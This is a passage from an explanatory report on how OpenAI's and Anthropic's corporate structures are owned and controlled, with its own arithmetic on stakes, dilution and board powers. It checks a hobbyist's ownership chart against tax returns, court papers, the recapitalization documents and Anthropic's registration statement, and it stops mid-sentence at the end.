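In the letter in the third row (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI told the attorney general in May that the nonprofit would "control and also be a large shareholder of" the new PBC. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what type of control it meant. A chart of the plan would have looked the same whether the nonprofit could appoint the whole board or only block a few decisions.

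Domdomegg writes that a German court ruling "confirms" OpenAI LLC as the parent of OpenAI Ireland. The source is a law firm's report on a case involving both companies, but two companies can be in the same lawsuit because they both provide a service, regardless of which owns the other. The charity's return for 2024 later listed OpenAI LLC as the Irish company's direct controller, so the placement was right, but the evidence Domdomegg had at the time didn't establish it.

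The link to Stargate combines two guesses, that OpenAI Infra Holdings belongs to OpenAI and that it holds OpenAI's stake in Stargate. Stargate is a data center venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The notes list the OpenAI company that holds the stake as "TBD", but the code lists it as Infra Holdings, which Domdomegg knew only as a name in the Delaware register.

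The 40% figure is also doubtful. Domdomegg's notes cite news reports that SoftBank and OpenAI each own 40% and committed $19 billion, while Oracle and MGX each own about 10% and committed about $7 billion. If ownership were proportional to the commitments, which total about $52 billion, SoftBank and OpenAI would each own about 36.5% (19 ÷ 52), and Oracle and MGX would each own about 13.5%. Partners can agree on a different split, so the reported shares may still be right, but they can't be calculated from the commitments alone and need their own source.

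Only two of the 31 lines in Domdomegg's code are dotted, the ones to and from Infra Holdings. The lines to the UK and Japanese subsidiaries are solid, although both links are inferences according to the notes. A reader who looked only at the chart would think those links were as well supported as ones that OpenAI stated in court.

### Mistakes that recur

A chart maker who uses "owns" for nearly every line is probably treating control as ownership. In Domdomegg's code, the line from the charity to OpenAI Group PBC is labeled "owns", although the charity held 26% of the equity after the recapitalization. Microsoft held the largest stake, roughly 27%. A 26% shareholder can't outvote the other 74%, so if the charity controls the company, it must have some other right that the label doesn't show. A good check is to ask what percentage each "owns" line stands for and whether that would be enough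 to choose the board.

In Domdomegg's chart, OpenAI Global HoldCo Inc. has a line down to OpenAI Global LLC but no line coming in from above. The court paper that mentions HoldCo lists it as a parent of OpenAI Global without stating who owns it. HoldCo may well belong to OpenAI Group PBC, but readers could take the missing line to mean that it has no owner. Wherever a box has no owner, the chart should show whether the company has none, whether none could be found, or whether nobody looked, because these mean very different things for control.

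Charts often mix years because their sources do. Domdomegg's code places OpenAI Global under the new PBC but still labels it a "Capped Profit Company", although the PBC replaced the capped structure. The charity's return for 2020 refers to a single "Partnership". That company later changed its form and name, so a chart showing the partnership alongside the later LLCs would also mix years.

Mixing figures from different years can also distort amounts of money. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, Microsoft first invested $1 billion in return for a share of profits capped at 100 times its initial investment, and its total investment passed $13 billion by 2024. The cap on the first billion was $100 billion. Applying the same multiple to the 2024 total would give $1.3 trillion, without any evidence that the later money came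 on the same terms. A reader can catch such errors by dating every link and figure and checking that the dates match.

Companies with similar names can be mistaken for one another. OpenAI Japan Ltd is a subsidiary of OpenAI LLC, while SB OAI Japan is the joint venture with SoftBank. "OpenAI Group" and "OpenAI Global" are even easier to confuse. Domdomegg's notes put "approximately 27%" next to Microsoft's interest in OpenAI Global, but the source they quote gives that figure for OpenAI Group. If OpenAI Group owned 80% of OpenAI Global, Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI Group would give it 21.6% of OpenAI Global (27% × 80%), before counting any stake it held directly. Anyone judging a chart should check the source's exact wording for any figure copied from one box to another.

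OpenAI encouraged this mistake. In its letter to the attorney general, it wrote of "its for-profit LLC, which has been under the nonprofit since 2019". None of the five LLCs listed on the charity's return for 2023 matches that description. OpenAI Global and OpenAI LLC, for example, were both formed after 2019. The closest match is OpCo, the former partnership, which isn't on the return. The phrase summarizes the business but doesn't match any company on a chart.

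A missing record can suggest concealment only where a rule required the record. Delaware doesn't require LLCs to publish a list of members, so a missing list doesn't indicate whether an LLC has something to hide. Nor does the lack of an operating agreement on the Delaware register. But it's worth asking why the charity's Schedule R doesn't list Aestas Management Company, the vehicle for employees' equity, because the schedule may have had to include it.

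*The OpenAI Files* accuses OpenAI of secrecy based on direct evidence, such as the agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing the company. Blank spaces in a structure chart are not further evidence of secrecy.

### How doubt adds up along a chain

A conclusion about who controls the company at the bottom of a chain depends on every link above it. If five independent links each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is

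0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. Each link looks solid, and the chain as a whole is only a little better than a coin toss.

A researcher's next step should depend on which links are doubtful. A chain with four links at 99% and one at 60% has about a 58% chance of being right, almost the same as the chain of 90% links. But finding one document that raises the weak link to 99% would lift the whole chain to 95%, while raising a single link to 99% in the chain of 90% links would lift it only to 65%. An hour spent on the one guessed link is therefore usually more useful than an hour spent confirming links that already come from court papers.

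Multiplying the probabilities works only if the links are independent, and often they aren't. Domdomegg placed eight regional or specialist companies under OpenAI LLC on the same reasoning, so if OpenAI had used a different parent for such companies, all eight placements could have been wrong. If five links each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right can be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever wrong together, to 90%, if they are always all right or all wrong. Shared reasoning also means that evidence for one link supports the others, so when the return for 2024 confirmed five of the eight placements, the remaining three became more plausible.

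By the same arithmetic, a large chart almost always contains an error somewhere. If each of the 31 lines in Domdomegg's code had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance of a flawless chart would be about 53%. At 90% per line, it would be under 4%, and about three lines would be wrong on average. One error is therefore a poor reason to discard a chart. A wrong parent for a company that only leases offices, such as Radix, would change nothing about who controls OpenAI's models, but a wrong link between the charity and OpenAI GP would have invalidated the whole chart.

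### The June 2025 chart against later records

Field's article and the press release describe the chart in *The OpenAI Files* but don't list its links. A fair test is to compare later records with the links that public documents supported in June 2025 and with the site's written description of the structure and the proposed change.

Later records supported the core of the old structure. The charity reported the same links through OpenAI GP for 2024 as for 2023. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same organization filled in the same form and may have copied the previous year's entries. The court disclosure statement of November 2025 is a better check because OpenAI prepared it for a different purpose. It listed OpCo as a subsidiary of OpenAI Global, as OpenAI had admitted in April.

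*The OpenAI Files* was also right that OpenAI planned to remove the limits on investors' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the charity now holds conventional equity and that all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in the PBC's value. OpenAI had announced this plan before June, so *The OpenAI Files* did not have to predict it.

A chart that followed OpenAI's own description of its restructuring literally would have had one link wrong. OpenAI announced in May that "the for-profit LLC under the nonprofit" would transition to a PBC, which suggests that an existing company would change its legal form. But the disclosure statement still listed all five LLCs from the charity's 2023 return, and OpCo, as LLCs. The PBC was a separate company, with OpenAI GP and OpenAI Holdings directly below it. News summaries also simplified the result. Perlo and Wu described a controlling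 nonprofit and a for-profit subsidiary, while the statement that OpenAI filed a week later showed at least six companies below the PBC.

The hardest claim to judge is the Tech Oversight Project's warning that the restructuring could transfer managerial control from the nonprofit's board to a for-profit corporation with duties to shareholders. Something like this happened on paper when OpenAI GP, the company through which the charity had managed the business, became a subsidiary of the PBC. But the charity kept the power to appoint the PBC's board, so it remained at the top of the structure, one step further from the operating companies.

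*The OpenAI Files* had also predicted a PBC "without a fiduciary duty to humanity", which turned out to be too pessimistic about safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) found that the PBC's directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make decisions in that area. The coalition still considered the outcome contrary to the mission, but called it a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained 20 concessions, and nobody drawing a chart in June could have known about most of them.

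The site's broader prediction, that the charity's board would lack the authority to hold OpenAI to its mission, can't yet be judged. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports early warning signs that the charity isn't overseeing the PBC as closely as the agreements intended, but says that much of the relevant information isn't public. A structure chart couldn't settle the question, because it shows who has the right to give orders but not whether they do.

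Public records also don't show who owns OpenAI Global HoldCo, which company holds OpenAI's stake in Stargate, or whether OpenAI GP still manages OpenAI Global and OpCo under the current agreements. OpenAI's admission that OpenAI GP managed both companies dates from six months before the recapitalization.

A public stock market filing would answer some of these questions. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that confidential filings, like the one OpenAI made in June 2026, typically come six to nine months before a listing, which would put OpenAI's listing between December 2026 and March 2027. Even then, the operating agreements of OpenAI's LLCs, the documents most likely to settle what OpenAI GP still manages, could stay private.

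## Updating the chart after OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI placed a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, between its charity and the rest of the group. Until then, the charity had run the business through OpenAI GP LLC and had a claim on any profits above the investors' caps. The recapitalization gave the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares in the PBC, a warrant that may bring it more shares later, and a special class of stock that lets it choose the PBC's directors. An updated chart needs a box for the PBC near the top, with new labels on the lines into it.

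### Which document shows what

According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the other 47%. The dollar values published at the time fit these percentages. Taylor valued the Foundation's equity at about $130 billion, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's at $135 billion. Both imply a company worth about $500 billion (130 ÷ 0.26 and 135 ÷ 0.27). This only weakly confirms the percentages, since all of these figures probably come from the same valuation.

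OpenAI's website describes the charity's control only as "special voting and governance rights". The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum of understanding with the charity, dated October 27, ties those rights to a class of shares called Class N Common Stock. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo LLC signed the memorandum on the charity's behalf, so a lawyer for the business signed an agreement about the charity's power over it. The signature also fits the earlier inference that OpCo is the main operating company.

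The PBC's certificate of incorporation creates the share classes. Delaware approved it at 8:07 a.m. on October 28, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post on a company-formation firm's blog. The 30-page certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 common shares and 5,517,192,706 preferred shares. These are the most the company may issue, so they shouldn't be used to calculate a holder's percentage stake. The final "1" in the common share total suggests that one class has a single share, most likely Class N, but that is a guess until it is checked against the certificate. Not For Private Gain cites a copy on DocumentCloud, a free archive of source documents.

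OpenAI's equity holders don't all have the same voting rights, because only the Foundation has Class N stock, and the certificate also provides for several series of preferred stock. OpenAI's website nevertheless states that all equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", which may be true of the right to share in the company's growth.

| Record | What it adds to the chart | Main limit |
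|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's website | Percentages at closing | No share counts; the company's own summary |
| California's memorandum | Class N, appointment of directors, six approval rights | Describes terms that OpenAI had yet to put into effect |
| Delaware's press release | The same appointment right, confirmed on the day of closing | Summarizes a longer legal statement |
| Certificate of incorporation | Share classes and the rules for removing directors | Authorized shares, not issued ones |
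| Court disclosure statement, November 2025 | The companies below the PBC | No percentages |

### Choosing the board with a quarter of the shares

As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board alone can appoint the PBC's directors, regardless of the size of its equity stake. The other shareholders held 74% of the equity at closing but could not elect any directors. They included Microsoft, whose stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's.

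The Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive, unlike its power to appoint them. The memorandum gives it the "sole power" to appoint directors but "the power" to remove them, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) makes the same distinction. Transformer reported a sole power to do both. Not For Private Gain, which checked the certificate, found that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director. The other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

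At closing, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken about 90% of the remaining votes (66.7 ÷ 74), assuming one vote per share. Microsoft would have had to take part, because employees and the other investors held only 47% between them. On a board of nine, which the PBC had by September 2026, the other shareholders could remove three directors a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. Those shareholders could still use the threat of removal to pressure a director who put the mission ahead of shareholder returns.

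A chart of the new structure should therefore have two lines from the Foundation to the PBC, labeled "appoints all directors (Class N)" and "owns 26%, October 28, 2025". The older label "manages" no longer fits the top of the chain. Under the old structure, the charity's board could decide business questions itself through OpenAI GP. It now chooses the people who decide them, and if it dislikes a decision on pricing, for example, its remedy is to replace directors. Safety and security decisions are an exception, because a committee of the Foundation's board has the right to approve them. Not For Private Gain calls the change from management to appointment a significant downgrade from the earlier "management-level control".

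The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its corporate governance guidelines or its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, create most kinds of new stock that would vote for directors, or amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out Class N for worse treatment. These vetoes protect the Foundation's right to appoint directors but don't give it any more power to run the company.

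A less flattering explanation for the charity's special votes is that OpenAI wanted to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025, when Musk was trying to buy the business, that OpenAI was considering such rights for this purpose. Rights like these often entrench a company's founders. As of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, so the Foundation's directors are mostly deciding about themselves when they consider replacing the PBC's directors. With this overlap, Class N protects the board from Microsoft and other large shareholders whether or not the directors put the mission first.

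### What could end the appointment right

The right comes with the Class N stock and doesn't depend on the Foundation's percentage ownership, so neither selling ordinary shares nor dilution would end it. The simplest way to end it would be for the Foundation to give up its Class N stock. Under the memorandum, that decision belongs to the Foundation's own board.

The Foundation could also approve an amendment that weakens the class or gives other shareholders a vote on directors. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to such an amendment or to a change of control. A notice that lacks material facts doesn't count as filed. The attorney general may hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense. These terms don't let the attorney general block the deal, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade the Foundation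 or go to court. The memorandum assigns disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

One of the six approval rights has an exception that is hard to interpret without the full certificate. The Foundation can veto new stock that votes on directors, but the PBC may still authorize more Class B Common Stock and issue it in acquisitions. This exception would be unnecessary if Class B could never vote on directors. Perhaps Class B gets that vote only if Class N no longer exists, which would be consistent with the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors today. Anyone charting the company should check Class B holders' rights before treating the Foundation's appointment right as permanent.

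OpenAI's share structure could next change ahead of a stock market listing, because companies often rearrange their share classes before going public. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain found no amendment to the PBC's certificate since the recapitalization, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers would survive a listing.

Tax law could also constrain the arrangement, because a private foundation and its insiders generally can't together hold more than 20% of a business's voting stock. After the recapitalization, some commentators speculated, perhaps because of the charity's new name, that it had become a private foundation. Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. If she is right, the 20% limit doesn't apply, and the charity keeps filing the ordinary Form 990 with Schedule R.

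### The return for 2025

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes at length from a *New York Times* article of December 1, 2026, about the Foundation's 2025 tax return. The $167 billion consisted of $140.2 billion in equity in the business and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and made about $41 million in grants that year.

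The $167 billion is the value of shares and a warrant, both of which are economic interests, so it does not measure the value of controlling OpenAI. Control was once recorded as worth nothing, and the power to choose the board may still be recorded that way.

The charity's economic interests became so large on paper because it exchanged its right to profits above the caps for ordinary shares in the PBC. Nobody traded the old right, so it had no obvious price. The shares are easier to price because investors had just bought similar ones at a $500 billion valuation. The charity was probably much richer in early 2025 than its balance sheet showed, and the recapitalization made part of that wealth visible.

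Whether the exchange made the charity better off is a separate question. Let C be the most that investors and employees could ever have taken out under the caps, and D the total that the business eventually distributes. Under the old terms the charity would get D − C once D passed C. With a constant 26% stake it gets 0.26 × D. The old terms are better for the charity when

D − C > 0.26 × D, which means D > C ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 × C.

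This comparison leaves out the charity's small original stake, the warrant, dilution and the time value of money. If C were $1 trillion, an invented figure, and the business distributed $1.2 trillion, the charity would receive $200 billion under the old terms and $312 billion under the new ones. If the business distributed $3 trillion, the charity would receive $2 trillion under the old terms and $780 billion under the new ones. So the new terms give the charity more if the business is moderately successful and much less if it is extremely successful, which is the case OpenAI had said the caps were for.

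OpenAI has not disclosed the caps as they stood in 2025, so outsiders can't calculate C. Their estimates of a fair stake vary widely. According to Transformer, AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a transaction at fair market value would have left the charity with more than half of the company. In January 2025, press reports had put the stake under discussion at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used. The Delaware Department of Justice hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal, but the department's press release gives no valuation. The California Attorney General relied on documents from OpenAI and agreed not to object on the understanding that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity.

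### Was the stake 26% or 28%?

The Foundation's equity went from about $130 billion at closing to $140.2 billion nine weeks later, a rise of nearly 8%. The value of a stake is the percentage owned multiplied by the value of the company, and the reported figure fixes only the product. If the Foundation still owned 26%, the company was worth

$140.2 billion ÷ 0.26 ≈ $539 billion.

If the company was still worth $500 billion, the Foundation owned

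$140.2 billion ÷ $500 billion ≈ 28%.

A rise to 28% would require something like the PBC buying back shares from other holders, and no such purchase has been reported alongside the figures. A higher valuation seems more likely. Business Standard reported that SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, finalized a $41 billion investment two months after the recapitalization, which may account for the increase. Adding $41 billion in cash to a $500 billion company gives $541 billion, and 26% of that is $140.7 billion, very close to the reported figure.

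This match works only if the 26% announced in October already counted the shares SoftBank was going to receive. If it did not, those shares would have diluted the Foundation's stake to 26% × 500 ÷ 541 ≈ 24%, and the company would have to be worth about $583 billion for that stake to reach $140.2 billion. The match may also be a coincidence, because "finalized" suggests that SoftBank had paid in installments, and any cash that arrived before October was presumably already part of the $500 billion.

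Two other possible explanations don't involve a change in the stake. An appraiser might have added value for Class N or applied a discount because the shares were hard to sell. The 26% might also refer only to common stock, as Not For Private Gain describes it, in which case $539 billion would be the value of the common stock rather than the whole company.

Calculating the Foundation's percentage stake at year-end would require either the value it used for the whole company at that date or both the number of shares it held and the number outstanding. Slashdot's quotation, EconoTimes and IT之家 repeat the dollar amounts, but none gives a year-end percentage or a share count. Slashdot's 26% is the figure OpenAI announced in October.

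The return is the next place to look, but even a complete copy may not show the charity's percentage stake. Schedule R's percentage column reports the charity's share of votes or its share of value, whichever is greater, so a charity that appoints the whole board could reasonably enter 100%. That entry would be accurate but would not show the 26% or 28%. The column for the charity's share of the corporation's year-end assets is more promising, because the IRS bases it on the value of the charity's stock. Dividing that amount by the PBC's total assets, once these are public, would give the percentage, unless OpenAI left the column blank, as it did for 2024. The valuation method on Schedule D would at least show whether $140.2 billion is a December figure.

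### The warrant

The $26.8 billion in rights to shares is presumably the warrant, since IT之家 uses the Chinese term for warrants in its account of the filing. A warrant is a contractual right to receive shares in the future, usually by buying them at a price fixed in advance. OpenAI says the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the PBC's share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the further the price is above that threshold, the more shares it will get.

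Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares were worth $10 in 2025 and the warrant covers 100 million shares at a set price of $100. If the price in 2040 is $99, the Foundation gets nothing. At $125, the gain is $25 on each of 100 million shares, or $2.5 billion, which the PBC could pay with 20 million shares. At $200, the gain is $10 billion, or 50 million shares. This is one common way to settle a warrant and fits OpenAI's description, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that its warrant works this way.

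OpenAI hasn't published the number of shares or the exact set price either. The warrant's reported value does little to narrow down the number of shares, because under the Black-Scholes formula, a standard method for pricing such rights, the value of a long-dated warrant depends heavily on how much the share price is likely to swing. With interest rates at 4.5%, no dividends and annual volatility of 40%, a 15-year right to buy a share at ten times today's price is worth about 22% of that share's current price. With volatility of 60%, it is worth about 52%. A $26.8 billion warrant could therefore cover shares currently worth about $123 billion (23% of a $539 billion company) at the lower volatility, or about $52 billion (10%) at the higher. Slashdot's wording, "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares", could also mean that the shares themselves are worth that much, which would be about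 5% of the company.

The timing is unclear too. Not For Private Gain describes the trigger as a tenfold increase within 15 years and raises the concern that it gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed where caution would serve the public better. According to OpenAI's description, the trigger depends on the share price when the warrant expires, in about October 2040. The price would then have to grow by an average of 16.6% a year to reach the target, and reaching it in 2030 would bring no extra reward. The Foundation would still have an incentive to favor a high share price over caution, but less incentive to hurry.

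It is also unclear whether OpenAI's valuation or its share price has to grow. Taylor wrote of a "valuation milestone", while the website refers to the share price. If OpenAI sells new shares, its valuation rises by the amount of money raised, even if the share price stays the same. If it issues many new shares, its valuation could therefore rise tenfold long before its share price does, so a share-price test is harder to meet.

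### Dilution in 2026

A chart that still shows 26% for late 2026 is almost certainly out of date. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced $110 billion in new capital in February at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. According to Not For Private Gain, the round had grown to $122 billion by March, with a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, which is consistent with the earlier $730 billion figure.

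Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% if all of the $122 billion went into newly issued shares:

26% × 730 ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

The calculation starts from 26%, which may not have been the stake at the end of 2025. The table applies the same method to the three possibilities from that date, ignoring any other shares issued in early 2026.

| Stake at end of 2025 | Company value that implies | Stake after the 2026 round | Value of the stake |
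|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | $583 billion | 20.6% | $175 billion |
| 26% | $539 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| 28% | $500 billion | 24.0% | $205 billion |

So a small uncertainty about December 2025 becomes an uncertainty of $30 billion three months later. In every row, the Foundation ends up with a smaller share of a more valuable company and the same power to appoint directors. Its protection against other shareholders removing directors weakens slightly. With the Foundation at 22.3%, the others would need about 86% of their own votes to remove a director, compared with 90% at closing.

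OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. If the PBC issued new shares for this, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3% to about 21.2%, and every other shareholder's stake would shrink in proportion. If the shares came out of the Foundation's holding, its stake would fall to 17.3%. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not clarified which option it has in mind.

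### What the trial and the stock market filing add

The trial of Musk's case against OpenAI revealed at least one rule missing from the recapitalization documents described so far. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks reports in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. The newsletter's source for the new rule is court documents from Musk's expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer.

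The new rule made little difference at first. At the recapitalization, dismissal would have taken a majority of the charity's directors, or five of eight, under the old rule. The new rule required two thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, or four of six, which was also a simple majority. After two directors joined both boards in July 2026, the new rule required six of eight votes, so three directors could block a dismissal. Under the old rule, dismissal would have required six of ten votes, and blocking it would have taken five.

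The two boards don't have the same members. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, so he no longer has the vote on dismissing Altman that he would have had under the old rule. The Foundation can still get around the supermajority by replacing PBC directors until enough of them are willing to dismiss the chief executive. How easily it can do this depends on the majority its own board needs to replace them, so the Foundation's bylaws are also worth requesting.

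The trial exhibits are also a good place to look for a capitalization table, a company's internal list of who holds how many shares of each class. A table dated late 2025 would directly resolve the question about 26% and 28%.

OpenAI's confidential filing in June 2026 adds nothing to the public record until the company publishes it. Inside Philanthropy (2026) notes that it is unusual for a charity to steer a company through a stock market listing, which is one reason to expect the prospectus to describe the Foundation's rights in more detail than usual. A prospectus normally describes outstanding warrants, and its audited balance sheets give the number of shares outstanding at the end of each year covered. With both that total and the Foundation's own share count for December 31, 2025, a researcher could calculate the Foundation's year-end stake without guessing what the company was worth.

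## Labs with no charity at the top

Among the leading US labs, only OpenAI has a charity that files a Form 990. For the others, the best available record depends on where the company is incorporated, who has invested in it and whether it is publicly traded. For each lab, it helps to ask who elects the board, who owns more than 10%, which document shows this and whether the public can get it.

The table gives the answers for late November 2026, except where it states an earlier date.

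| Lab | Who elects the board | Owners above 10% | Best document | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' company has 50.1% of the vote for the other three | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, both without votes | Stock market registration statement and amendments | Free |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through his votes in SpaceX | Musk | SpaceX's securities filings | Free |
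| Google DeepMind | No separate board that matters; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of Alphabet's votes | By votes, Page and Brin; by value, apparently nobody | Alphabet's yearly proxy statement | Free |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Zuckerberg, about 13% of the shares | Meta's yearly proxy statement | Free |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Liang, about 84% in early 2025 | Chinese company register | Free, but often hard to reach from abroad |
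| Mistral | Depends on its articles and a private shareholders' agreement | ASML, about 11% in September 2025; founders' stakes unpublished | French company register; ASML's announcement | Articles free, agreement private |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unpublished | Unpublished | Delaware certificate | For a fee |
| Thinking Machines | Unpublished; Mira Murati reportedly controls the board's votes | Unpublished | Delaware certificate | For a fee |

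### Anthropic's trust before the stock market filing

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a Delaware "purpose trust", which pursues a stated aim and has no beneficiaries. Delaware has no public register of such trusts, so for three years outsiders had to rely mostly on what Anthropic chose to disclose.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect some of the directors. At first it could fill only a minority of the seats, but its share was due to grow to a majority. In May 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The appointment was useful evidence that the trust exercised its right in practice. The trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board.

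By July 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the fifth seat was still open. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic announced that two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had left. Trustees elect their own successors, so control over a majority of Anthropic's board ultimately rests with people whom no outsider elects, much as it does at OpenAI's charity.

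Anyone can buy a copy of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware and read how many directors the Class T stock elects and when that number rises. But the certificate doesn't include the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees.

That agreement could be changed in three ways, according to a 2023 account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change, as could the trustees and the directors until the trust gained its board majority. A supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them. The required supermajority would grow over time, but the account didn't give its size at any date. Anthropic also didn't publish how large a stake stockholders needed, or how long they had to hold it, before they could enforce the trust's terms.

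Critics argued that without these numbers outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust had real power. If Amazon, Google and a few funds had held enough votes to meet the threshold, they could have abolished it. The criticism was fair on the evidence available, though it didn't show that the trust was powerless. Before October 2026, a careful researcher charting the company would have drawn a line from the trust to the board and noted that stockholders could abolish the trust under unpublished conditions.

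### Google and Amazon in court papers and accounts

Court papers from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, in which Anthropic wasn't a defendant, revealed in early 2025 that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), a contract capped the stake at 15%. Lawsuits against a company's investors can therefore reveal contracts that neither side would have published.

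A bankruptcy had already exposed another stake. The crypto exchange FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021 and owned roughly 8% of the lab when it collapsed. Its estate sold about two thirds of the shares in 2024 for $884 million and the rest a few months later for roughly $450 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt to reconstruct Anthropic's finances from public records, incorrectly reports $884 million as the price institutional buyers paid for the whole stake. Because a bankruptcy judge had to approve the sales, the estate filed papers identifying buyers and the number of shares each one bought.

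Amazon's stake was harder to work out. As a listed company, Amazon has to value its investments every quarter, and it reported a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic for the third quarter of 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a commercial research page, found another markup on the Anthropic preferred stock in Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, gave less detail. In the first quarter of 2025 it reported an $8 billion gain on an unnamed private company, which journalists identified as Anthropic.

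An investor's accounts are good evidence that it holds a large stake, but they give the stake's dollar value rather than the percentage of the company it represents. Amazon had also invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares at a set price. In June 2026, Fortune still described the conversion terms as undisclosed.

Without the conversion terms, it is hard to infer an investor's stake from the amount invested. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Amazon's and Google's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. A $1 billion note becomes 478 million shares at the lower price or 198 million at the higher one. With about 13 billion shares outstanding after the listing, those are stakes of 3.7% and 1.5%.

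News reports also disagree about when Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic. Infobae dates the investment to 2024, while Fortune dates it to April 2026, as the first part of a commitment of up to $40 billion. Fortune's date is more likely, because its article appeared only weeks after the event and $10 billion is far more than Google was known to have invested in Anthropic in 2024.

### What the registration statement added

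Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026 and announced the submission without giving a price or the number of shares. AllMind searched the Securities and Exchange Commission's database on September 6 and found nothing from Anthropic since the start of August. Reuters then saw a copy of the draft and published details on September 28, in an article The Straits Times carried as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The public version followed on October 26, nearly five months after the confidential submission.

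Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed that the trust, through Class T, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also disclosed that the founders control 50.1% of the general vote, which earlier public descriptions of the trust had not included. Their company, Founder LLC, gets this voting power from a single Class F share and can use it to elect the other three directors.

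The founders decide by majority how to use that vote, and each continuing founder gets one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, have two of the seven votes, so they need two more founders to win. Before the filing revealed five share classes and seven founders, PitchBook (2026) had called it an open question whether a dual-class structure would give the siblings control.

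Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports from the amended filings that Amazon will own 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the listing, all in non-voting Class N shares. Google held about 12.6% beforehand, so the 14% figure in the court papers was close but no longer exact.

These percentages were slightly out of date by the first day of trading. Anthropic calculated them assuming an offering of about 825 million shares, but the company and its founders sold about 980 million. If Amazon kept its 1.92 billion shares and nothing else changed, its stake would have been about 14.5%.

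Amazon also has a 12% ownership cap that it chose not to waive, according to Infobae. It can still hold 14.7% of the shares, presumably because the contract measures the cap against a larger total, such as one that includes notes and employee options not yet turned into shares. Using the 12% figure would therefore understate Amazon's stake. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of the larger number then outstanding.

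The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of the founders' voting power. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7% of the total and 33.9% of Class N, which gives

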